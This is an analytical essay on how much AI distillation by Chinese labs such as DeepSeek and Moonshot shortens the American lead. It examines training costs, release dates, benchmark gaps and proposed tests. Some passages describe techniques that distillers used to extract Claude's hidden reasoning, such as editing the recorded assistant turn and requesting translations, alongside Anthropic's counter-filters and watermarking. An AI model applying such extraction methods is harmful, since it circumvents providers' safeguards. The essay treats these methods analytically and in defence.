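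All three cases also involve fairly small models, and a flagship model may gain less from a teacher. Epoch AI also notes that frontier labs can keep their best models to themselves, and that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. It describes its evidence as patchy, and it estimates what distillation could achieve, not what DeepSeek or Moonshot gained from it.

A several-fold saving is close to the residual of 3.3 in the example above, but the match doesn't confirm either figure, because the residual's range is wide enough to fit a saving of 10% or ninefold as well.

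### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The best-known figure in this debate is a price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which it calculates by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
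| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, since it is only a rental price for chips. It covers V3, not R1, although people have often quoted it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI.

SiliconANGLE (2025) repeats a similar figure, $4.6 million for a trillion-parameter Kimi model, which CNBC got from an anonymous source. At V3's cost per FLOP, pretraining K2 would have cost $4.8 million, so this figure probably also covers only a final training run.

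Final runs are a small part of what labs spend on research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024, and for 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Zhipu's in periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its $5.6 million run would imply a total R&D computing cost of $25 million to $58 million. That estimate is rough because the percentages cover all the models each company released in a period, and a lab's experiments may contribute to several of them.

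The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 excludes all data costs, so the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that it omits the "true cost" of any distilled data. It also excludes the cost of developing the early R1 model that helped train V3, though that model was DeepSeek's own.

Buying a rival's answers would probably not have added much to DeepSeek's $5.6 million total. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to train the models distilled from R1 would cost $43,000. To double the total, DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion tokens, which is more than the highest estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax together took from Claude before February 2026. The agencies also say that the labs paid less by buying subscriptions in bulk.

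The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data without American models. That could be far more than $43,000, and it would better measure distillation's contribution. But the agencies don't estimate it, and dollars may be the wrong unit. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. For a lab limited by chips rather than money, the better measure is how many hours of chip time it saved by using a rival's answers.

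Such a saving might show up in spending records. Denain and Wu reason that a lab that can learn from the leaders, through distillation or otherwise, needs fewer experiments and so can spend a larger share of its computing budget on final runs. MiniMax spent 22.6% on final runs, which fits this prediction, and in its February accusations Anthropic attributed more exchanges to MiniMax than to any other lab. But Zhipu, which Anthropic later accused too, spent about the same share on final runs as OpenAI. MiniMax's share also falls to 12.2% if the final runs for its video models are excluded, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes video research.

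## Release dates and the lag behind the frontier

Release dates are public, so anyone can check them against an accusation of distillation. A lab can't train on a model's answers before it has access to that model. It also needs time to collect the answers, train on them and finish the later stages of training. If a teacher became available $W$ days before the student's launch, the lab could have used it only if

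$$W\ge c+s$$

where $c$ is the time needed to collect a useful set of answers and $s$ is the time from then until launch. If the teacher came out after the student, $W$ is negative and the claim is false. If $W$ is small, some uses of the teacher are impossible and others aren't.

Meeting the condition proves little, because every older model meets it. A launch soon after a rival's is also weak evidence of distillation. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told Lambert in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, that OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new model about every six weeks. If their two schedules are unrelated, a follower that launches on a random day will launch, on average, two weeks after the latest release from either company.

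### Why Fable 5 has two start dates

The White House's claim that Kimi K3 drew on Claude Fable 5 depends heavily on dates. The day after Michael Kratsios made the accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked it on X. In the post, which Shen quotes, Xian wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS".

But Fable had first launched on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to it, citing national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable the model for every customer to comply. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was sending Fable a test message about once a minute, lost access at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time on 12 June. Anthropic announced on the evening of 30 June that the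 model was widely available again, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models* (2026). Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of access to 1 July, the day Xian started counting from.

Sources also differ on K3's launch date. Xian gives 15 July and The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) gives 17 July. The table uses 16 July, the date in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

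| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | 37 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables it | 34 |
| 1 July | Access returns | 15 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 | 0 |

Moonshot could therefore have queried Fable for about three days in June and 15 in July. Xian's count leaves out the June days, but they matter because Moonshot could have kept training on answers from those days while Fable was offline.

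A lab that is ready can collect a useful set of answers in three days. MiniMax evidently was ready, since it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Moonshot averaged 250,000 exchanges a day across all Claude models between May and July. At that rate, three days would yield 750,000 exchanges, almost as many as the examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Long agentic tasks need many exchanges per example, but even at 50 exchanges each, the lab would have 15,000 examples, enough for a cold start.

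The time from collection to launch is harder to estimate. Anthropic probably has the best evidence, because it watched MiniMax's campaign from data generation to the launch of the finished model and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product roadmap. It didn't publish how many days that took, a figure that would help outsiders judge whether 15 or 34 days was enough for Moonshot.

### Which stages of K3's training fit

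Moonshot AI pretrained K3 in four stages on progressively longer texts, then fine-tuned it on worked examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine expert versions and combined them into the final model.

Pretraining K3 doesn't fit in Xian's 15 days. Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed how many chips, tokens or GPU-hours it used, but the earlier estimate was 0.97 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the per-chip speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, finishing in 15 days would take between 22,000 and 48,000 chips. With 5,000 chips, it would take two to five months. Xian is almost certainly right that Moonshot didn't train K3 from scratch after 1 July, but the accusation could still be true, because Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in a later stage of training.

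Fine-tuning is much quicker. By the $6ND$ rule, those 5,000 chips could train K3 on 100 billion tokens of Fable's text in about ten hours. Training on long conversations would be slower, but would still take days rather than months.

The time needed for reinforcement learning is the main reason to doubt that all nine of K3's experts started from Fable's answers. Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes for K3, and doing that in 15 days would have meant starting about 40 every second. Much of this work probably happened before July, so the experts can hardly all have started from Fable's answers unless Moonshot collected those answers in June.

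Adding Fable's outputs to one expert's training at a late stage would have been easier. Moonshot could have trained its programming expert on a batch of Fable's solutions, given it more reinforcement learning and then combined it with the other experts. The final model would have learned from that expert, perhaps without training directly on any of Fable's text.

The table gives rough judgments of what was possible. Moonshot hasn't published a schedule, so any of them could be wrong.

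| Use of Fable's outputs | Work left afterwards | Using answers collected by 12 June | Starting on 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for most of pretraining | Nearly everything | No | No |
| Examples for all nine experts | Nine reinforcement learning runs, combining, testing | Possible but tight | Very unlikely |
| Examples for one expert | Part of one run, combining, testing | Possible | Possible but tight |
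| Grading attempts | The rest of the run, combining, testing | No, because grading needs live access | Possible for a small share |

Lambert and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagree about grading. Thompson argues that distillation matters more as labs do more reinforcement learning, because a strong model can judge each attempt. Lambert replies that large runs involve millions of attempts, so having Fable grade them would be "insanely expensive" and slow. He adds that it might work no better than a grader the lab built for the purpose.

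The reported traffic supports Lambert. Even if Fable had graded one attempt in each of Moonshot's 250,000 daily exchanges, it would have graded only 3.75 million attempts in 15 days, about 7% of the number of sandboxes. But a lab could send Fable only the hardest cases, or train its own grader on a small set of Fable's judgments, as *Writing-Zero* did with Claude's.

Lambert accepts that Chinese labs distil. He thinks they use strong models such as Opus for some of their worked examples, and that this can gain them a few months in a specific domain. The blogger thezvi goes further in *On Kimi K3*, arguing that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", clearly contributed to K3 but is nowhere near the full explanation for it. One of thezvi's reasons is that Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little. That is a plausible motive, but it applies equally to Opus, which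 stayed online throughout.

Moonshot AI also says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, the work of making low-level chip software run faster. It doesn't give a date, but K3 could already program well before its final training ended. If Fable's answers arrived only near the end, they would have improved a model that was already good.

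Proof that Moonshot had queried Fable before 16 July wouldn't settle the matter either. Its launch post compares K3 with Fable on dozens of tests. Some of Fable's scores come from public leaderboards and at least one set from a third party, but others seem to come from Moonshot's own runs. A provider's records would have to show which queries were for those tests and which were to collect training data.

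Ruling out distillation from Fable wouldn't rule out that K3 was distilled from other models. Anthropic says that most of the Moonshot traffic it describes went to Opus, and the September advisory lists several Claude models from 2025 among Moonshot's teachers. Those models were available long before K3 launched, so their release dates place no real limit on how Moonshot could have used them.

### DeepSeek's listed teachers

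The advisory's account of DeepSeek is harder to reconcile with release dates. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The table shows which version of DeepSeek's models each of the 12 could realistically have helped train.

| Listed teacher | Release | Earliest plausible student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
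| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1 update, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI release. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

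At least eight of the 12 teachers therefore came out after the original R1. DeepSeek kept the name R1 for its May 2025 update and used the name V3 for a whole series. If the agencies also meant these later revisions, every teacher on the list could have been used to train at least one DeepSeek model. But the advisory's end date of mid-2025 is too early for Sonnet 4.5, though it might include Grok 4, which came out in July.

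That reading weakens two of the advisory's other claims about DeepSeek. The R1 that the agencies describe as "released in early 2025" is the original model, and most of the listed teachers can't have contributed to it. The agencies also complain that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out distilled data, but none of the eight later models can have supplied data for the original V3.

The list also doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the most obvious possible source for R1's reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied ordinary answers, but they don't produce long reasoning like o1's. The agencies may have withheld evidence about o1, or they may have listed every model DeepSeek queried without matching each to a student model. Either way, the published list provides very little evidence about R1, the model that started the dispute.

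The advisory has the same problem with MiniMax. Its list of teachers for the M2 model includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a few weeks after M2. Again, the agencies may have meant a later version, since MiniMax released M2.1 in December. These mistakes make it hard to tell which models benefited from the campaigns, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

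### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found an average lag of 7 months, but the gap between the best American and Chinese models has varied widely, as SCSP shows using Epoch's Capabilities Index. SCSP read most of the index values off a chart, so they could be off by about a point.

| Date | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| July 2026 (Fable 5 and K3) | 5 |

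The American frontier rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 when Fable launched in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, a 9-point gap corresponds to about 7 months and a 3-point gap to two or three months.

K3 scored 158. If the American frontier had risen in a straight line, it would have passed 158 about four months before Fable's launch, or five months before K3's. So K3 launched 37 days after Fable but was about five months behind the frontier on this index.

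The gap hasn't followed the reported scale of distillation. It shrank by 23 points before February 2025, although the agencies date the campaigns only from late 2024. It then widened during a period when the agencies say several Chinese labs were distilling. If querying rivals' models were the main cause of convergence, the opposite pattern would seem more likely. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because Chinese labs could have trained on public collections of ChatGPT's answers before 2025, American labs may have sped up, and a single strong model such as R1 can move the gap by several points.

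K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score also falls exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models, according to thezvi. If Fable had given K3 a large and unusual boost, we might expect a score above the trend. But the trend doesn't show what Chinese labs would have achieved without distillation, because it includes earlier models that the accusers say learned from American ones.

### The lag on different benchmarks

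Brand complains that people argue about how many months behind the frontier every new open model is, with each side picking benchmarks that favour its case. Moonshot AI's own results for K3 could support several estimates of its lag.

| Test | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
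| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 64.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 41.4 |
| APEX-Agents | 37.6 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 39.4 | 38.5 |

K3's lag behind the four American models depended on the test. It beat all four on SWE Marathon, a programming test, and overtook Fable on Terminal Bench within 37 days of Fable's launch. But on APEX-Agents, it trailed all four, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are older than Fable. K3 beat Fable on about a third of the 35 tests in Moonshot's full table.

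These comparisons aren't perfectly fair, because Moonshot ran different models in different agent software, and some of Fable's scores may include answers from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable refuses a request. Moonshot itself says that K3 trails Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and is noticeably worse to use.

Outside assessments also vary. Axios reports that developers in a blind test by the evaluator Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, or building the parts of a website or app that users see. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts K3 within three points of Fable overall. Brand, who used K3 for his own programming, found its code simple and readable but said it missed unusual cases that OpenAI's models caught. He rated it about level with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

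K3 does well on many coding tests but trails Fable by 10 points on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. This pattern could mean Moonshot distilled selected skills, since Anthropic said in February that Moonshot was targeting coding, agentic work and computer vision. But we would expect the same pattern without distillation, because programming is well suited to reinforcement learning and every lab wants to sell programming tools.

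The interval between Fable and K3 also depends on which launch of each model one counts. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so the interval can be anything from 15 to 48 days. Lambert adds that outsiders may need another month to run and adapt such a large model well. Closed labs do much of that work before they announce a model, so comparing announcement dates can make an open model seem closer to the frontier than it is in practice.

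### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

Suppose the leader's capability rises by $r$ points a month from a starting level of $L_0$. A follower that depends entirely on the leader reproduces each level after a delay of $d$ months:

$$F(t)=L(t-d)=L_0+rt-rd$$

A follower that works independently, at the same pace but from a lower starting level $F_0$, has

$$F(t)=F_0+rt$$

If $F_0=L_0-rd$, the two lines are identical. If scores rise 1.2 points a month, a follower with a steady five-month lag stays 6 points behind whether or not it is copying, so more benchmark results would not show which is true.

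Parallel growth is plausible for Chinese labs. Lambert had expected the rising cost of training to leave open models further behind, and was surprised that it hadn't. He and Brand suggest several reasons. The labs have more chips than they did a generation ago, partly through smuggling and overseas data centres, and they have started to buy training data and practice tasks. They also have fewer customers to serve than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of their computing power for research. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier.

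A change in the leader's pace would be more informative. If the leader doubled its speed to 2.4 points a month, a fully dependent follower would do the same five months later. Its lag would stay at five months, although the gap would grow to 12 points. An independent follower would continue at 1.2 points a month and fall further behind.

Even then, the delay would show only that the follower depended on the leader somehow, perhaps through its papers, former staff or announcements rather than by distilling its outputs. Distillation would be easier to separate from these other explanations if followers lost access to a model's answers while everything else stayed the same, as could happen when a lab withholds a model from the public. Fable's suspension was too short for this, and Moonshot could still query Opus during it.

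## Tests that could settle how much of the lead distillation erases

Sokhansanj argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that governments should ask how much distillation contributes before they commit to new restrictions on AI models. Researchers could track a follower's progress after it loses access to the model it distills from, train the same model with and without a frontier model's outputs, inspect a lab's training records, or mark a model's answers and look for the mark in later releases. Events in 2026 have already started some unplanned loss-of-access tests.

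### When a follower loses a teacher

The more a lab relies on a frontier model's answers, the more its progress should slow after the provider cuts it off. Anyone with benchmark results can check this by comparing how fast the follower's own scores rose before and after the cutoff. The follower's distance from the leader is a less reliable measure. If the leader stops releasing models, it also stops raising the public frontier, so the visible gap could shrink even while the follower slows down.

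Any slowdown would also be delayed, because models already in training use answers the lab collected earlier, and the lab can reuse those answers in later models. The test therefore measures only what continued access adds, which is probably less than distillation's total contribution.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so Chinese labs probably couldn't collect its answers in bulk. Yet Lambert (2026) wrote in *Interconnects* on 30 October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had "by all measures" crossed the same threshold of hacking ability. Zhipu had published the model's weights over a month earlier, at most about 176 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. That lag is shorter than Epoch AI's average of 7 months for Chinese models, so withholding Mythos caused no obvious delay.

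This fits weak dependence, but strong dependence could have produced the same dates. Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general sale in June, was suspended, and returned on 1 July. A follower that took three months to learn everything from Fable would also have reached the threshold by the end of September. This is less likely because Fable's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and because Anthropic has described only one attempt by Zhipu to query Fable, which Zhipu abandoned. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also accuses Zhipu of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models. Hacking depends on general programming skill, which Zhipu could have learned from many models.

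Kimi K3's results raise a similar difficulty. Moonshot could query Opus 4.8 throughout K3's final months of training, but Fable for only about 18 days. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 tests out of 35 and Fable on only 12, according to scaling01. K3 did better against the model Moonshot could query for longer, as we would expect if K3 depended on distilling them. But Fable is the stronger model, so K3 would probably have done worse against it anyway.

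### Anthropic's new defences

Anthropic started a better test in autumn 2026, when it made Claude's hidden reasoning much harder to extract. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three measures:

- With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, customers who opened accounts after 31 August can't edit the record of Claude's side of a conversation, which distillers had done to coax out its reasoning.
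- Automatic filters block attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic said on 12 October that, on early evidence, these methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company applying the figure to reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting many of Claude's final answers.

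A 99% cut in volume could also remove much less than 99% of the benefit. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. If every one had contained useful reasoning, a 90% cut would leave about 750,000 a month, and a 99% cut about 75,000. By comparison, DeepSeek used only thousands of examples to prepare R1 for reinforcement learning.

It is too early to see an effect from the defences. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, so it must have done most of the training before the defences could make much difference. On 28 October Lambert predicted that the leading open labs would make "substantial steps" within two to three months, and named GLM 6 and Kimi 3.5 as possible releases. If these models improve as much as their predecessors did, that will be evidence that the labs don't depend heavily on Claude's reasoning, especially if later models do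 too.

A disappointing generation of follower models would be harder to interpret. The newsletter ChinaTalk argued in November that a new American rule on remote access to chips would slow China's AI, and that effect would overlap with the effect of limits on distillation. Distillers can also switch to less protected models, as Anthropic warns, so followers might keep improving even if they depend heavily on American outputs. Switching may be getting harder, since OpenAI published a post called *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November.

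Followers also help one another. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports that people in the Chinese industry say DeepSeek's open releases supply a nearly frontier base model, and other labs close the remaining gap through post-training. A lab that lost access to Claude could still benefit, through those releases, from answers DeepSeek had collected. Comparing labs that kept access with labs that lost it would then make access look less important than it is.

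Another change is Anthropic's pause on general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It can't have affected any follower yet, because Anthropic still sells its existing models. If the pause lasted, a follower that depended entirely on Claude and ran five months behind would keep improving until about spring 2027, then level off. A follower that also learned from OpenAI's and Google's models might not slow down at all.

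### A worked example with exposed and withheld skills

Researchers get a useful comparison when a provider blocks one skill and keeps selling others, for example if it stopped answering advanced hacking questions but still helped with programming. The table gives invented scores for a follower lab in that case.

| Skill | Six months before the block | At the block | Six months after | Gain before | Gain after |
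|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (withheld after the block) | 32 | 40 | 46 | 8 | 6 |
| Programming (exposed throughout) | 38 | 50 | 62 | 12 | 12 |

The simplest difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the programming gain from the hacking gain after the block:

$$(46-40)-(62-50)=-6$$

Losing the teacher cost the lab 6 points, if its hacking would otherwise have improved as fast as its programming. But hacking was already improving more slowly before the block. Comparing the change in each skill's pace allows for this:

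$$(6-8)-(12-12)=-2$$

Six months without the teacher set the lab's hacking ability back by about 1.5 months, the time it would need to gain 2 points at its earlier pace of 8 points in six months. The estimate would have been close to zero if the lab didn't depend on the teacher at all. It would have approached −8 if the lab depended on the teacher completely, because hacking ability would have stopped improving once the lab had used up its stored answers.

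Even this version can mislead. Programming lessons carry over to hacking, so the lab still gets some help with the withheld skill, and the estimate will be too small. A lab might also hold back a dangerous skill on purpose, which would look the same as losing a teacher. Researchers would need scores for many skills at several labs, because two skills at one lab are too few to measure how much the gains vary by chance. Providers are best placed to run the test because they know what they blocked and when.

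### Training the same model twice

A paired training run would measure the contribution more directly. Existing experiments of this kind mostly use small models, but researchers could run one at a realistic scale:

1. Start with a large base model whose pretraining data contains as little model-written text as possible.
2. Give one copy worked examples from a frontier model, and let the frontier model grade its attempts and help build practice tasks.
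3. Give another copy the best available substitutes, such as an open model's answers, its own successful attempts or examples written by people.
4. Train both with the same number of chip-hours, counting the time the second copy spends generating its own examples.
5. Compare their scores at several points during reinforcement learning.

The frontier model's computation shouldn't count towards the total, because a follower that buys answers doesn't use its own chips to produce them. If distillation matters a great deal, the distilled copy should stay well ahead however long reinforcement learning continues, but if it matters little, the other copy should soon catch up. The extra computation the other copy needs to catch up would give a compute multiplier for distillation.

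DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of the price. The company put the cost of pretraining V3 at $5.3 million in chip rental. If post-training costs 10% as much, the low end of what DeepSeek reported for V3.2, one run costs about $530,000. Training each version three times would cost $3.2 million, or $9 million to $20 million at Kimi K3's estimated scale. These estimates assume a suitable base model already exists and exclude salaries and failed experiments.

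Repeating the runs matters because two identical runs rarely get the same score. If scores vary by $\sigma$ from run to run, the standard error of the difference between two versions, with $n$ runs each, is

$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With $\sigma=1.5$ points and three runs each, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points and the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, so a real benefit of 2 points could easily go undetected.

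Anthropic has already run a comparison that resembles part of this design. 许 reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Full reasoning therefore reduced failures by about 30%. But both students learned from Claude, so the 8.6-point gap measures only the value of full reasoning over summaries. Claude's summaries would have added about 2 points if a student trained on another source had scored 70%, and about 22 if it had scored 50%.

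Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the chips to run the whole experiment and can use their own models as teachers, but they have a commercial interest in the answer, so outside supervision would be important. Moonshot or Alibaba could test the training methods it actually uses, though publishing the result might mean admitting to distillation. A university or government institute would be more neutral, but would need a provider's permission to train on its model's outputs. Whoever ran the experiment would have to tune both versions equally well, or the result would partly reflect which one the engineers had worked on more.

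### An audit of training records

A paired run shows how much distillation could add to a model. An audit could supply the details about training data that technical reports leave out, and so show how much distillation actually contributed to Kimi K3 or Qwen.

The lab's internal tests would be the most useful records. Developers often try out a dataset on a small model before adding it to a large one. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, suggests that staff at frontier labs may be tracking their own compute multipliers. If Moonshot had calculated a multiplier for a batch of Claude's answers, an auditor could start from that figure instead of guessing from the number of exchanges. Large gains in such tests, or a rush to find replacements after Anthropic closed accounts, would suggest that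 the lab depended heavily on the data, while small gains, or a decision to drop the data with little loss, would suggest that it depended on it only slightly.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a scheme that could be a starting point for a test. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. One example company uses 64% of its computing power for research to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers, and leaves 7% idle. The scheme is meant to slow AI development, but an auditor with similar access could also look for distillation by comparing how much synthetic text a lab trained on with how much its own models wrote.

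Suppose a lab trained on a trillion synthetic tokens and its own models generated only 200 billion. The other 800 billion must have come from outside. Computing records alone probably wouldn't reveal this. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need

$$2\times(37\times10^{9})\times(800\times10^{9})\approx5.9\times10^{22}\text{ FLOP}$$

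to write 800 billion tokens. That is under 2% of V3's pretraining, before counting rejected answers and the lower efficiency of chips when they generate text. A discrepancy that small could disappear into the idle time in Larsen and Dean's example, so the auditor would need token counts as well. Even then, the missing text might have come from an open model running on rented chips.

Accused labs have little reason to let an auditor inspect their records while the US government is threatening sanctions. They might agree if the auditor kept trade secrets confidential and a clean result removed the threat. A lab could still delete or relabel records before the audit, and it might not know that a contractor's data had come from Claude.

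### Marked answers

Anthropic's existing watermark could show that a future model was trained on Claude's text. To connect a model to a particular extraction, Anthropic would have to give each group of suspected accounts its own mark. If Moonshot's accounts received one mark and Alibaba's another, finding Moonshot's mark in a Kimi model would be strong evidence that the model was trained on Claude's answers to those accounts. Resold conversations could still carry a mark from one lab to another, and rewriting the text could weaken the mark.

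Using many marks creates a statistical problem. If each test has a 0.1% false positive rate, checking a model for 200 marks gives

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx18\%$$

so there would be an 18% chance of at least one false match. The provider could demand stronger evidence for each mark, but splitting the same answers among 200 groups would also leave fewer examples of each mark for the model to learn from.

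Finding a mark still wouldn't show that the answers helped. A provider could test this by randomly varying the quality of its answers. It might divide programming into 40 narrow skills, then give suspected accounts full-quality answers for 20 chosen at random and a weaker model's answers for the rest, marking both sets. If a later model carried both marks and improved by 9 points on the skills with full-quality answers and 8 on the others, the better answers added only about 1 point. If the gains were 9 and 3, they added about 6. Random assignment addresses the common objection that labs may distil most heavily in the areas where they also do the most work of their own.

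Only the provider could run this experiment, and some innocent customers would get worse answers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still be up to a million requests in every billion. The experiment would also compare distilling from good answers with distilling from poor ones, rather than with no distillation.

### How many months distillation might save

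Until someone runs these tests, estimates of the lead erased will depend mainly on assumptions. One way to get an estimate is to convert Epoch AI's guess about computing into time. Suppose distillation makes a follower's computing power $m$ times as effective. Without it, the follower would have to wait for better methods and more chips to make up the difference. If methods improve by a factor of $g$ a year and the lab's computing power grows by a factor of $h$, the wait in months is

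$$E=12\times\frac{\ln m}{\ln(gh)}$$

The table assumes that the follower's computing power grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The entries are in months.

| Gain from distillation | Methods improve 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 4× | 6.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 8× | 9.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

A fourfold gain, which is within the range Epoch AI suggests, would save about 4 to 7 months. Adding that to the average lag of 7 months gives a lag of 11 to 14 months without distillation, so distillation would have erased between a third and a half of the lead. If export controls kept the follower's computing power flat, the same gain would save 6 to 15 months. These figures are probably too high for a lab that could find good substitutes for a rival's outputs.

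Lambert and Denain discussed whether distillation explains the gap in their September podcast. Lambert's earlier view that distillation isn't crucial may be fairly close, when measured in months, to the several-fold saving that Denain's colleagues at Epoch AI suggested, although the two sound far apart. Lambert has also said that distillation can gain a lab a few months in a specific domain, and a twofold saving corresponds to two or three months in the table.

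Comparing Chinese models with American open models gives another rough estimate. In early December Lambert said Chinese models were four to six months behind the closed frontier, while American open models had usually been eight to nine months behind. If Chinese labs without distillation would be as far behind as American open labs, distillation would be saving them two to five months.

But the two groups differ in other ways. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, thinks a lack of talent holds American open labs back and rates Moonshot's team above that of Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines has also trained on Kimi's outputs, so it isn't a clean comparison. One new model can change the result too. Two days after its release on 1 December, Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *How Far Behind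 Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Nobody has shown that distillation caused any of that 84-day difference.

### If American labs slowed down

An American slowdown would be another test of dependence. On 1 December tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that what matters for such a slowdown is how the gap between American and Chinese models would change, rather than its current size. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice tasks, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a significant influence and is relatively fixable.

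The 5-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of what is at stake. At the frontier's pace of 1.2 points a month, it is worth about four months. Suppose American labs halved their pace to 0.6 points a month:

- A fully independent follower would continue at 1.2 points a month and overtake them after about eight months.
- A follower that only copied the leader would keep its old pace for four months, then slow down too. It would stay about 2.5 points behind and never overtake.
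- A follower that owed half its progress to American outputs would draw level after a little over a year. If the American labs also cut off its access, and it found no substitute, it would progress at 0.6 points a month and stay 5 points behind.

Blocking distillation would make a slowdown much safer for the United States if followers depend on it heavily, and would achieve little if they don't. Real followers wouldn't fit either case exactly, because they also learn from papers and former employees.

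In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months matters less than America's advantage in AI computing power, which is about nine times China's, and that this advantage will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. If distillation made Chinese training four times as efficient, America's advantage in training would shrink to just over twofold. But China would still have only about a ninth as much computing power for running AI systems that do research and other work.
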